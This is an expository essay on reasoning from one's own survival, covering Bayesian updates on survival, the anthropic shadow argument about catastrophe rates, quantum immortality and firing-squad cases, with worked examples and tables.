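# Survival-conditioned reasoning: the anthropic shadow, quantum immortality and lethal gambles

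## Three ways to reason from one's own survival

Survival-conditioned reasoning starts from the fact that the reasoner is alive. An agent looking into its past finds only histories it survived, and when it tries to imagine what it will experience, it can imagine only futures in which it lives. Two well-known conclusions rest on this. The anthropic shadow is the thesis that past records understate how often catastrophes happen, since the worst catastrophes would have left nobody to read the records. Quantum immortality is the claim that, if every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, one should always expect to find oneself alive. Both conclusions assume one's own survival but use that assumption very differently, and a small example shows the difference more clearly than the full-sized cases.

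An agent owns a device that is either harmless or deadly. A deadly device kills its user with probability 1/2 at each use, independently of earlier uses. The agent at first thinks the two possibilities equally likely, then uses the device ten times and survives. How probable is it now that the device is deadly, how risky is an eleventh use, and should the agent use the device again if doing so brings some benefit?

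### What to believe about the device

The textbook method for the first two questions is Bayes' rule. The agent starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior) and multiplies it by the probability of the agent's evidence if that hypothesis is true (the likelihood). It then rescales the products so that they sum to one. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, stresses that evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis relative to another exactly to the extent that the evidence is more likely under the first.

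A harmless device gives ten survivals probability 1. A deadly device gives them probability (1/2)^10, or 1/1024. So:

P(deadly | ten survivals) = (1/2 × 1/1024) ÷ (1/2 × 1/1024 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/1025

The eleventh use kills only if the device is deadly, and then only half the time, so the risk of death is 1/2050. This reasoning is the *full update on survival*: the agent adjusts its credence in each hypothesis about the danger in proportion to how probable survival was under that hypothesis.

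Counting people gives the same answer. Suppose two million people each own such a device, and half of the devices are deadly. After ten uses, all the owners of harmless devices are alive, and so are about 977 of the million owners of deadly ones. Those 977 people are badly misled by their clean records, but they make up only about one in 1025 of the survivors.

A survivor who makes the full update can still have reason to feel unsafe, because the prior also counts. Dynomight, in *datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines a hobbyist who juggles chainsaws every weekend for a few months without injury and concludes that the hobby is safe. The months without accident are evidence of safety, but not enough to outweigh the strong reasons for thinking the hobby dangerous. The same can be true of the device. An agent who began 99.99% sure that it was deadly would still be about 91% sure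 after ten survivals, and should put the risk of dying on the next use at about 45%.

Many people feel that the full update is wrong, because the agent could not have observed its own death and so seems to learn nothing from observing that it is alive. This intuition has a respectable basis in what statisticians call selection effects. Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, describes a net that cannot catch fish shorter than 20 cm. If a hundred fish caught with this net are all 20 cm or longer, that is no reason to think the lake has no smaller ones. If survival works like the net, the agent should take its survival for granted under each hypothesis and update only on its other observations.

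In *within-hypothesis conditioning*, the agent assumes its own survival separately under each hypothesis, so survival cannot favour one over another. Once the agent is assumed to have lived, surviving ten uses is certain whether the device is deadly or harmless. The probability that it is deadly therefore stays at 1/2, and the eleventh use carries a risk of 1/4, as would a use after ten thousand survivals.

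A line of algebra shows where the two methods part. Write S for the agent's survival, E for whatever else it has observed, and H for a hypothesis. The likelihood of everything the agent knows splits into two factors:

P(S and E | H) = P(S | H) × P(E | S and H)

The full update uses both factors, while within-hypothesis conditioning discards P(S | H) and keeps only the other. In the device example, the agent has observed nothing besides its survival, so the remaining factor is 1 under both hypotheses and the agent's belief does not change.

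It can move in a surprising direction when there is something else to observe. In the forum thought experiment *No Anthropic Evidence*, a hidden coin toss decides whether a gun is loaded. In each round, the player may toss another, fair coin. Nothing happens if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the trigger is pulled, and the player dies if the gun is loaded or goes free if it is empty. The player may also quit, but quitting carries a 75% chance of death whether or not the gun is loaded. In the original version the player sees a thousand heads in a row, but ten are enough here.

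Ten heads have probability 1/1024 whether or not the gun is loaded. The full update therefore leaves the probability of a loaded gun at 1/2, and the player does better to continue, since playing on until tails comes up means an overall 50% chance of death. Within-hypothesis conditioning gives another result. If the gun is loaded and the player has survived ten rounds, the tosses must all have been heads. If the gun is empty, the player would have survived any tosses at all, and a run of ten heads was a 1-in-1024 fluke. The probability of a loaded gun jumps to 1024/1025. In terms of the two factors:

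| | P(S given H) | P(E given S and H) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun loaded | 1/1024 | 1 | 1/1024 |
| Gun empty | 1 | 1/1024 | 1/1024 |

The factors cancel exactly, so a player who discards one of them sees an alarming imbalance that is absent from the complete evidence. It then quits, accepting a 75% chance of death to avoid what it believes is near-certain death if it continues. Within-hypothesis conditioning therefore makes an agent more fearful than the full update does, but not necessarily safer.

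The conclusion also depends on what the player has observed. One commenter on *No Anthropic Evidence* points out that a player who knows only that it has survived, and has not seen the coins, should conclude that the gun is most likely empty. After ten rounds, the probability that the gun is loaded is 1/1025, as in the device example. Survival is evidence about a danger when the danger made survival less probable, but in the full update it counts only to the extent that other observations don't already account for it.

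### Whether to count the outcomes in which one dies

To decide whether to use the device an eleventh time, the agent needs to value the possible outcomes as well as form beliefs about the device. Suppose continued life is worth 1 to the agent, death is worth 0, and surviving the use brings a prize worth *g*. If the risk of death is *r*, the ordinary expected value of using the device is (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*), and the value of leaving it alone is 1. Using it is worthwhile when *g* exceeds *r*/(1 − *r*).

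An agent that has made the full update will take the gamble for a prize worth slightly more than 1/2049 of its life. An agent that has conditioned only within each hypothesis will require a prize worth more than a third of its life. These thresholds differ by a factor of several hundred because the agents disagree about how likely the device is to kill them. Both count their own death as a loss, weighted by the probability they assign to it.

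*Survival-conditioned choice* changes how the agent values its options, averaging over only the outcomes in which it survives. Using the device scores 1 + *g*, because the agent gets the prize in every outcome in which it lives, and leaving the device alone scores 1. Any prize, even a penny, is therefore enough to make using the device the better option. Neither score depends on *r*, or on whether the agent thinks the device is deadly with probability 1/1025 or 1/2, or is certain that it is. If deadly and harmless devices paid survivors different prizes, the agent's beliefs would affect which prize it expected, but the chance of dying would still not count against using the device. Another commenter on the gun game similarly concludes that, for a player who does not care about the branches in which it dies, playing and quitting are equally good and the probability that the gun is loaded is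 irrelevant.

Within-hypothesis conditioning makes the agent in the device example think an eleventh use is about five hundred times as risky as the full update implies, whereas survival-conditioned choice makes it act as if there were no risk. If both are mistakes, they are mistakes in opposite directions and need separate arguments. An agent can adopt either, both or neither. If it adopts neither, it makes the full update, believes the device is almost certainly harmless, and still weighs the remaining 1/2050 risk of death. If it adopts both, it refuses to learn from its survival, believes the risk is 1/4, and uses the device anyway because it disregards the cases in which it dies.

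The slogan "I can only ever observe that I survived" blurs the difference between past and future survival. The agent already knows that it survived the ten past uses, and the dispute is over how that knowledge bears on the two hypotheses. It does not yet know whether it will survive the eleventh use, which depends partly on what it decides. The slogan gives no reason to treat future survival as assured, even to someone who thinks that past survival teaches nothing.

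### Observers, reference classes and branches

The owner of the device existed before the first use and could have worked out every likelihood in advance, but a species that studies its own geological record never had that chance. If its history had gone badly enough, none of its members would be around to hold any belief. Some philosophers conclude that the evidence in such cases includes both what the world is like and which of its observers one is.

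A belief of that kind, about who, where or when one is, is called a *self-locating belief*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells the philosopher John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but not that he was that person. Philosophers often compare this to having an accurate map without a "you are here" arrow.

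To see how such beliefs could affect the device case, suppose a million people receive devices from a single batch, which is equally likely beforehand to be all harmless or all deadly. After ten uses there are a million survivors if the batch is harmless and about 977 if it is deadly. A survivor wonders which batch it was. The earlier head count used a mix of harmless and deadly devices, but here every device is the same kind, and the number of people left to ask depends on which kind it is.

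One rule for such cases is the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA). As Bostrom states it, observers should think of themselves as picked at random from among all the observers there are. In his simplest illustration, the world is a prison of a hundred cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, with one person in each. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. The *reference class* is the set from which one treats oneself as drawn, and its boundaries are open to dispute. If the survivor's reference class is everyone who received a device, a random member had a 1/1024 chance of surviving a deadly batch and was certain to survive a harmless one, so the probability of a deadly batch is 1/1025. If the class contains only people who have survived ten uses, SSA leads to within-hypothesis conditioning, because every member has survived under either hypothesis,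 and the probability stays at 1/2.

SSA also favours hypotheses with fewer observers once an observer learns who he is. Thomas imagines two equally probable worlds, one with 10 people and the other with 100, and a man who does not at first know which person he is. His chance of being Jacob is about 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one, so learning "I am Jacob" favours the small world by a factor of ten.

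The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) has the opposite effect. It gives a world extra weight in proportion to the number of observers in one's own position that it contains. In Bostrom's version, which he states in order to reject it, one takes account of being an observer by multiplying the prior of a hypothesis with *i* observers by *i* and then rescaling. In the example of Jacob, this favours the large world by ten to one at the outset, and learning "I am Jacob" cancels the advantage. For the single batch, SIA weights the two hypotheses by their 977 and 1,000,000 survivors, so the probability of a deadly batch is again 1/1025, even if the reference class contains only survivors.

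According to the *many-worlds interpretation* of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum experiment happens, each in its own world or branch. Suppose a quantum measurement decides whether a deadly device fires. Each use then leaves the agent alive in one branch and dead in another, and after ten uses there is certain to be a branch in which the agent has survived all ten.

Branches can differ, however, in *branch weight*, the squared amplitude of a branch's term in the overall quantum state. The weights sum to one and play the role of probabilities in ordinary quantum theory, where the Born rule assigns each outcome a probability equal to its squared amplitude. The branch in which the agent survives ten uses of a deadly device has 1/1024 of the weight that the agent had at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*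 (2002) calls this weight a "measure of existence" and adds that people do not feel it, so things look just as bright to an observer whose measure is tiny. An agent might conclude that the lost weight does not matter, since it will be alive somewhere and will notice nothing missing. If it acts on that conclusion and averages only over the branches in which it lives, it is making a survival-conditioned choice. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, calls the inference from many worlds to certain survival a fallacy and attributes it to a misunderstanding of how probability works when every outcome occurs.

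## The argument that survival hides past catastrophes

Geologists estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth or supervolcanoes erupt partly by finding and dating the traces of past events. If those traces are a fair sample, counting them gives a rate. According to the anthropic shadow argument, the sample is not fair, because geologists can exist only on planets that escaped the worst catastrophes.

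In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), the astronomer Milan Ćirković used this idea against the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which holds that complex life hardly ever arises. Supporters think Earth's history must be unusual because its catastrophes were mild enough to spare life but severe enough to clear the way for new species. Ćirković answered that any intelligent species would find such a history in its past, so the record of one inhabited planet cannot show what is typical. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) applied the idea to estimates of future risk.

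### A single catastrophe

Both papers begin with one possible catastrophe in a fixed period of the past, such as a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. The *catastrophe rate*, P, is the chance that the catastrophe happens in that period. The *survival chance*, Q, is the chance that observers or their ancestors survive it if it happens. Pr denotes probability in the formulas below, because P already stands for the catastrophe rate.

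Observers can exist today because there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or because there was one and their ancestors lived through it, which has probability PQ. The model assumes that observers are certain to exist if nothing happened. By Bayes' rule:

Pr(eruption | observers exist) = PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

This is never greater than P. The formula multiplies P by Q and divides by 1 − P + PQ, the overall chance that observers exist. That chance is a weighted average of 1 (no eruption) and Q (eruption), so it cannot be smaller than Q.

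The overconfidence factor, η, measures the size of the gap. It is the true catastrophe rate divided by the chance that observers have such a catastrophe in their past:

η = P ÷ Pr(eruption | observers exist) = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

In Ćirković's example, the probability P of a Toba-scale eruption in a given million years of human evolution is 0.5, and the probability Q that humanity survives it is 0.1. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and observers survive on 50 of those. The 500 planets without an eruption also have observers. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or one in eleven, therefore have an eruption in their past. The true rate is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

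Survivors cannot correct this bias by pooling their data. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, imagines observers from many planets combining their fossil records. The joint record still shows one eruption for every eleven planets, because it includes no data from planets that lost their observers.

If observers survive on 90% of the planets that have an eruption, the effect almost disappears. Observers then remain on 950 planets, and 450 of those, or about 47%, have had an eruption. The overconfidence factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.06. The table gives the factor for other values.

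| Survival chance Q | η when P = 0.5 | η when P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.91 |
| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99.01 |

For rare events the factor is close to 1/Q. An event that half of all planets survive is at most twice as frequent as it appears in survivors' histories, so the distortion is large only for catastrophes that almost no planets survive.

The result also assumes that a quiet period always leaves observers. Ćirković has doubts about this. He thinks that the impact 65 million years ago, by a body 10 to 20 km across, had to be about the size it was for humans to evolve, because a smaller one would have cleared away too little and a larger one too much. If catastrophes sometimes help observers to evolve, survivors' histories could contain more of them than is typical, a possibility Ćirković allows for in a note. If a quiet period leaves observers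 only with some probability *s*, the formula makes past catastrophes overrepresented whenever Q is greater than *s*. Past catastrophes are therefore underrepresented only if they make observers less likely overall. That is plausible for an eruption during the existence of the human species, but less obvious for earlier mass extinctions.

### Catastrophes that nobody survives

As Q approaches zero, the overconfidence factor grows without limit. When Q is zero, observers will always find no such catastrophe in their past, whether its chance in each period was one in a billion or 99%. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that, for events that would certainly kill everyone, people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

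The main example Ćirković and colleagues use is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would destroy everything it reached. Some physicists have considered whether a particle collider could trigger it. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that there was little to fear, since cosmic rays hit the Earth and the Moon at far higher energies than any collider of the near future could produce, and both bodies have lasted about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody could have observed a different outcome. They find the same mistake in a 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, which appealed to the age of the solar system.

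Sandberg considers whether other evidence could rescue the cosmic-ray argument. Suppose the danger is that a collision turns a planet into a very dense object. Lucky observers might then expect most neighbouring planets to have imploded already. But an implosion would probably release enough energy to sterilise the solar system, so the neighbours' survival is subject to the same selection effect. Distant supernovae are more useful because a star can explode far away without killing observers, and physicists have argued that a serious danger would produce many more supernovae than astronomers see. Vacuum decay can't be checked this way because it spreads at the speed of light, so observers would see no sign of it before it reached them.

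The conclusion about Q = 0 therefore applies only to estimates based on the observers' own past. Ćirković and colleagues accept that astronomers can estimate the chance of a collision with a black hole from knowledge of the stars near the Sun. They also accept a bound on vacuum decay from Max Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), which uses the ages of planets to avoid the selection effect.

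### Repeated catastrophes

The 2010 paper extends the model to N periods, in each of which a disaster may happen. Written with P and Q, the chance that observers exist and find exactly *k* disasters behind them is:

Pr(*k* disasters and observers exist) = C(N, *k*) × P^*k* × (1 − P)^(N − *k*) × Q^*k*

C(N, *k*) is the number of ways to place *k* disasters in N periods. Without the last factor, the formula gives the probability of *k* heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability P. The last factor is the chance of surviving all *k* disasters. Summing over every possible *k* gives (1 − P + PQ)^N, the chance that observers survive all N periods.

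With P at 0.5 and Q at 0.1, about one planet in 400 still has observers after ten periods. Those observers have just under one disaster in their past on average, compared with the five expected from P alone.

Ćirković and colleagues then treat both P and Q as unknown, start with every combination equally probable, and work through a history of four periods. A record with no disasters gives no information about how deadly disasters are, but a record with two is evidence that they are not very deadly, since the observers' ancestors must have survived both. Given that record, a survival chance of 0.1 becomes a hundred times less probable than one close to 1.

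Sandberg applies similar reasoning to nuclear war. In his model, international tension rises or falls at random, with equal odds, and one possible state is a war that leaves no observers. In histories that never reach this state, moves towards safety outnumber moves towards danger, so survivors see a world that seems to calm down by itself. The distortion is greater for moves in the distant past than for the latest ones, which have had little time to lead to war. Sandberg infers that estimates of the risk of nuclear war based on close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis may be too low, though he adds that nobody can tell from the historical record how large the error is.

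### Which records should have gaps

Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect a hazard if it could have destroyed humanity or its ancestors, if its frequency is uncertain, and if estimates of that frequency rely mainly on evidence from the Earth. They name asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts (the most energetic known explosions in space), and extremely strong solar flares. For the first three, they contrast the physical source of future events with the record of past ones:

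| Hazard | Source of future events | Record of past events |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts | Near-Earth objects and comets that cross Earth's orbit | Craters and shocked glass |
| Supervolcanoes | Hot spots capable of producing supereruptions | Calderas, volcanic ash and ice cores |
| Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts | Nearby stars that could explode, and their motions | Chemical anomalies and stellar remnants |

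The expected gap in each record depends on how severe the catastrophes were and when they happened. A catastrophe can prevent observers from existing now without killing everything, because life can take tens of millions of years to recover from a mass extinction. Ćirković and colleagues illustrate this with the half-serious suggestion that some dinosaurs might have become intelligent. The impact that killed them would also have left the planet unfit for new observers two million years later, but it did not prevent humans from appearing after some 65 million years.

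On a chart of severity against date, a sloping boundary therefore separates the events that observers could find from those they could not. The more recent an event is, the less severe it can have been. Ćirković and colleagues call the region beyond this boundary the anthropic shadow. For example, a 100-km body cannot have hit the Earth in the last million years, and they think none can have hit in the roughly 545 million years since animal and plant fossils became abundant.

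Two episodes of volcanism may have come close to preventing our existence. Supervolcanism may have triggered the extinction 251 million years ago that killed up to 96% of non-bacterial species, but life has had time to recover. The far more recent Toba eruption may have reduced humanity to about a thousand people. Survival bias would also hide recent stellar explosions close to the Earth, but astronomers can reduce this bias by observing other galaxies. The Moon offers a similar check on impacts because, as Sandberg points out, its craters are free of the bias. However, Ćirković and colleagues caution that nobody can precisely date a large set of lunar craters, and that most of the big ones come from an exceptional bombardment about four billion years ago.

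The 2010 paper plots the sizes of known craters on Earth against their ages as a possible illustration of the shadow. The corner for large, recent craters is empty, and the only clear exception to the trend is the crater from the impact 65 million years ago. This is weak evidence for the effect, because large impacts are so rare that the last few million years would probably contain none even if nobody's existence depended on it. Sandberg notes that erosion also removes small, old craters, which thins out the opposite corner and adds to the appearance of a diagonal boundary. He labels the boundary on his own version of the chart "speculative".

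### Why past and future seem different

Much of the argument's appeal comes from an asymmetry between past and future. In *None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, Ćirković (2008) observes that we will never find traces of a 20-km asteroid impact from the last million years, because such an impact would have left no one to search. An asteroid of that size could still strike the Earth in the next million years.

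Someone who knows that P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, but has not yet looked at the geological record, should give a probability of 1/11 to an eruption in the last period and 1/2 to one in the next. The volcano is equally dangerous in both periods, but the probabilities differ because the person's existence today depends on what happened in the last period and not on what will happen in the next.

The calculation is correct, but it starts from a known value of P, whereas geologists know the record and want to infer P from it.

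### From fewer catastrophes to a higher estimate

The 2010 paper moves from one problem to the other when it describes the true probability of an eruption as 5.5 times "our initial estimate". The paper gives no explicit formula for correcting an observed frequency, but the single-event model suggests one. If *f* is the observed frequency, setting it equal to PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ) and solving for P gives:

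P = *f* ÷ (Q + (1 − Q)*f*)

A geologist who knew that Q was 0.1 and found eruptions in one period out of eleven would use this formula to raise her estimate from 1/11 to 1/2. Writers often state the general claim without the intermediate reasoning. For example, the EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* describes the shadow as a bias in any attempt to estimate extinction risk from observed frequencies.

The forum essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* accepts that survivors' histories contain, on average, fewer catastrophes than P implies. It disputes that survivors should therefore estimate a higher rate than the one they observe. The first claim compares possible histories for a single value of P. Estimating P means comparing values of P given a single history, and planets with a higher P are less likely to have any survivors. Thomas argues that this lower chance of survival cancels the supposed bias.

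The formula for repeated disasters in the 2010 paper supports the critics' view. It gives the joint probability of the record and the observers' existence, and its survival factor, Q^*k*, does not contain P. For a fixed Q, the record is therefore evidence about P in the same way that *k* heads in N tosses is evidence about a coin's chance of landing heads. If all values of P were equally probable beforehand, the most probable value is now the observed frequency, *k*/N. Ćirković and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

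The higher estimate comes from dividing the formula by (1 − P + PQ)^N, the chance that observers survive. The most probable value of P then becomes the corrected one, which is 1/2 for the geologist with one eruption in eleven periods. This division is within-hypothesis conditioning, because it assumes survival at every value of P. The fact that survivors see fewer catastrophes does not justify that assumption, so the anthropic shadow argument needs another reason for it.

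## Whether one's survival is evidence that catastrophes are rare

The corrected estimate of the catastrophe rate leaves out any evidence about that rate from survival itself. The usual defence is that people could not have observed their own extinction, so they learn nothing from observing that they survived. This defence relies on the general principle that an observation is not evidence if the observer could not have observed the opposite. Philosophers were arguing about that principle well before the first papers on the anthropic shadow, and their main test case was a man who survives a firing squad.

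### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie introduced the case in 1989. In a version from *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen 2012), the prisoner knows that the shooters will either miss on purpose or fire at random in his general direction. They fire, and he survives. Suppose there were ten shooters and each random shot had a one in two chance of killing him. He was certain to survive if they meant to miss, and had one chance in 1024 if they fired at random. As with ten uses of the device, his survival therefore favours deliberate missing by 1024 to 1.

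Kotzen finds it intuitive that the prisoner has learned something, even though he could never have observed that he was dead. The philosopher of science Elliott Sober holds a view that implies otherwise. Sober was attacking the fine-tuning argument, which says that the constants of physics are more likely to fall in the narrow range that permits life if a designer set them than if mindless processes did. He replied that our observation of such constants is subject to a selection effect, because observers can exist only where the constants permit life. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, objected that this view would force Sober to reject plainly correct inferences in everyday cases. Weisberg blamed a confusion about which information an agent should treat as background.

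Kotzen states the rule behind Sober's objection. Let E be the observation and I the agent's information about how the observation came about. E then favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more probable under the first, *with I assumed under both*. The rule is well motivated, since people should use all the evidence they have. In Kotzen's example, a man who knows only that a snake is approaching has reason to fear for his life, but not if he also knows it is a harmless corn snake. The rule causes a problem when I includes the fact that the prisoner is alive to look around. His survival then has probability 1 whether or not the shooters meant to miss, so it no longer counts as evidence for either hypothesis.

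It is hard to say what information belongs in *I*. If *I* includes everything about the process of observation, it includes the result, and then no observation is ever evidence for anything. A defender of the rule therefore needs a criterion that includes the fact that the prisoner is alive but excludes ordinary results. Sober would include all the information about the process, but Kotzen does not see how Sober can then exclude the result. Weisberg would include only conditional statements about what the agent could not have observed. On Weisberg's view, the prisoner may assume that *if* he observes anything after the shots, he will observe that he is alive. That is true however the shooters aimed, and assuming it does not change his 1/1024 chance of surviving random fire, so his survival is still evidence about how they aimed.

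The full update needs no such boundary, because it uses the probability of everything the agent knows. In the fishing example, the size of the net's holes is equally probable whether the water has mostly large fish or mostly small ones, and the net can catch only large fish in either case, so the catch is not evidence for either possibility. The prisoner's survival, by contrast, is about a thousand times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

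Someone might accept that survival is evidence for the prisoner, who existed before the shooting and could have worked out his chances, but deny it for a species whose existence was itself at stake. Kotzen answers this objection with a thought experiment. In it, doctors put the egg you grew from in a dish just after fertilisation, then either stored it carefully or threw it around the lab. You did not exist beforehand in any sense that would let you form expectations, yet your existence now seems to be evidence that the doctors were careful.

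Kotzen allows that an opponent can reject these intuitions, but he thinks doing so has a drawback, because a survivor and a bystander would then be entitled to different conclusions. A spectator who sees the prisoner walk away can conclude that the shooters probably meant to miss, but under Sober's rule the prisoner cannot conclude this, even though he knows everything the spectator knows.

### What makes a sample of survivors biased

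Survivorship bias is a real error, and Thomas notes that the philosopher Toby Ord counts the anthropic shadow effect as a form of it. Thomas tests the comparison by changing two familiar examples so that the verdict on each reverses.

In the first example, David looks for ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has ever had a fatal heart attack, but this isn't evidence for the diet, because David would presumably have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random, and all ten had lived to 100, that would be excellent evidence. If the diet doubled a person's chance of reaching 100, it would make this result about a thousand times as likely.

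David ends up with ten centenarians in both versions, and a centenarian cannot have died of a heart attack at sixty, so his possible findings are the same. The versions differ in how he got the sample.

The same reasoning applies to the fishing net. If the angler knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, its large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could not have caught any.

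A sample of survivors is biased when the selection method would have produced survivors whichever hypothesis was true. Survival then has the same probability under each hypothesis, so an agent loses no evidence by assuming it, and within-hypothesis conditioning gives the right answer.

The imaginary pool of fossil records from many planets is biased in this sense, because only planets that still have observers can contribute to it. The observers who share these records should correct their figure from one eruption per eleven planets to one per two. If they later learned how many planets had lost their observers, they could add those eruptions to the total and would again get one per two.

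A single planet's record of its own past is different if nobody chose the planet because it had survivors. If catastrophes had been frequent there, the planet would most likely have had no observers.

None of this depends on the sample consisting of observers, as Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*. He considers a puzzle in which three people receive emeralds in one century and five thousand people do in a later one. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know the date seems to have a 5000/5003 chance of living in the later century. Burock replaces the people with green balls in two groups, and the calculation stays the same.

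He also shows that the probabilities depend on the method of selection. In his example, one box contains a single marble and another contains a hundred. If someone picks a box by a fair coin toss and shows you a marble from it, the marble is equally likely to have come from either box. If they instead draw a marble at random from all 101, it is a hundred times as likely to have come from the fuller box.

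Burock says that the value of an observation depends on what the set-up guaranteed and what it left to chance. By that test, our survival is evidence about volcanic eruptions. But he also holds that "I observe myself" cannot favour one theory of the universe over another, because any theory worth considering must be compatible with our existence. That conclusion would support the anthropic shadow, but being compatible with survival is much weaker than guaranteeing it. If each period has a 1/2 chance of an eruption, and observers have a 0.1 chance of surviving each eruption, they have only about one chance in 720 of lasting eleven periods. In the first marble game, you were sure to see a marble whichever box the coin selected. If one of the boxes had been empty 719 times out of 720, seeing a marble would have been strong evidence for the other box.

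### From an ordinary coin to a volcano

Thomas's own argument begins with a case he calls Supervolcano. Earth has one inhabitant in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with chance Q. Jack is the Nth Earthling, where N is large. He knows Q but not P, and he knows from the geological record that eruptions have occurred in a fraction *f* of the periods so far. Thomas claims that Jack should be confident that P is close to *f*, just as he could estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from many tosses. Thomas argues for this by starting with a coin and changing one feature of the case at a time.

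*The ordinary coin.* Jacob wants to know how often his favourite coin lands heads. He tosses it N times and gets heads in a fraction *f* of them. If the coin's chance of heads is P, the probability of this result is proportional to:

P^(*f*N) × (1 − P)^(N − *f*N)

This is largest when P = *f*, the only value at which the slope of its logarithm, *f*N/P − (N − *f*N)/(1 − P), is zero. The peak also gets narrower as N grows. If 8 of 20 tosses are heads, that result is about two-thirds as likely with a fair coin as with a coin that has a 0.4 chance of heads. If 160 of 400 tosses are heads, it is only about one three-thousandth as likely. Whatever Jacob thought at first, enough tosses will make him confident that P is near *f*, as long as he had not ruled out the relevant values.

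*The barking dog.* Jacob's dog Gemma watches him toss the coin. Each time it lands heads, she barks with known probability 1 − Q, but she never barks. After *f*N heads, the probability that she stayed silent throughout is Q^(*f*N), whatever the value of P. The coin's bias can affect the barking only by affecting the number of heads, which Jacob has already counted, so he learns nothing more about P from her silence. Someone in the next room who heard no barking and could not see the coin would learn something about P, because silence is more likely when there are fewer heads.

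If heads are eruptions and barking is extinction, this is the earlier formula for repeated catastrophes, with *f*N in place of *k*. P appears only in the two factors from the ordinary coin. The result also holds beyond Thomas's case. Jack need not know Q, provided that his initial opinions about how often volcanoes erupt are independent of his opinions about how deadly they are. If a quiet period leaves observers only with probability *s*, rather than with certainty, the formula gains a factor *s*^(N − *f*N), which doesn't contain P either. So the observed frequency needs no correction even if catastrophes help observers to evolve and survivors' histories therefore contain unusually many of them.

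In *The Martian*, Mars has its own line of generations and no risk of extinction. Jill, the Nth Martian, studies Earth and learns that eruptions have occurred there with frequency *f* and that none was fatal. Her position resembles Jacob's, except that the events she studies affect how many people ever exist. An eruption that ended life on Earth would have prevented all later Earthlings from being born, whereas Gemma's barking presumably doesn't affect the population.

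Thomas expects critics to object at this step. The calculation for the coin assumed that, if the chance of heads is P, one should expect heads with probability P before seeing the toss. Suppose a fair coin will decide between the two worlds of the earlier example, one with 10 people and one with 100. If Jacob gave each result a probability of 1/2 before he knew who he was, learning that he is Jacob would favour the smaller world. He would then be 10/11 confident, before the toss, that the coin will produce the smaller world, whereas the assumption requires a probability of 1/2.

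Jacob can match his beliefs to the coin's chances before he learns who he is or afterwards, but in this example he can't do both. Thomas says he should do so afterwards, since that is the normal situation in which people reason about chances. The alternative would make ordinary predictions about coins depend on how the tosses might affect the size of the population. Thomas thinks it matters far less what someone should believe when he has no idea who, where or when he is. This choice is defensible, but Thomas acknowledges that it is disputed in the wider literature on observers.

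The last change is from Jill to Jack on Earth, whose existence depended on there being no fatal eruption. If the anthropic shadow is real, it should appear here. Thomas lets Jack and Jill share all the knowledge they can. Both know how eruptions work, how many there have been, and that Jack is the Nth Earthling and Jill the Nth Martian. The main thing they cannot share is that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill".

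The shadow could affect Jack alone only if "I am Jack" were more probable at some eruption rates than at others, even given everything else the two of them know. But both already know that they both exist. Whatever the eruption rate, that shared knowledge leaves each of them with two possibilities about who they are, and Thomas sees no reason to think one more likely than the other. Learning which is true therefore gives neither of them evidence about the eruption rate.

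One might reply that Jack, unlike Jill, could have known without looking that no eruption had been fatal. Thomas answers that Jack knows this only because he knows he is the Nth Earthling. He had to find that out, and before he did, he could not have ruled out being Jill.

### One eruption in eleven periods

In the earlier example of an eruption rate that seems 5.5 times too low, suppose Q is 0.1 and the record covers eleven periods with one eruption. We can compare the hypothesis that the rate is 1/11, the observed frequency, with the hypothesis that it is 1/2, the corrected estimate.

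| | Rate 1/2 | Rate 1/11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observers survive all eleven periods | 0.00139 | 0.391 | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that they survive | 0.386 | 0.0986 | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.000537 | 0.0386 | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The first row is (1 − P + PQ)^11, the chance of surviving eleven periods. The last row is the probability of one eruption in eleven periods, multiplied by the 0.1 chance of surviving it. Dividing the last row by the first gives the middle row.

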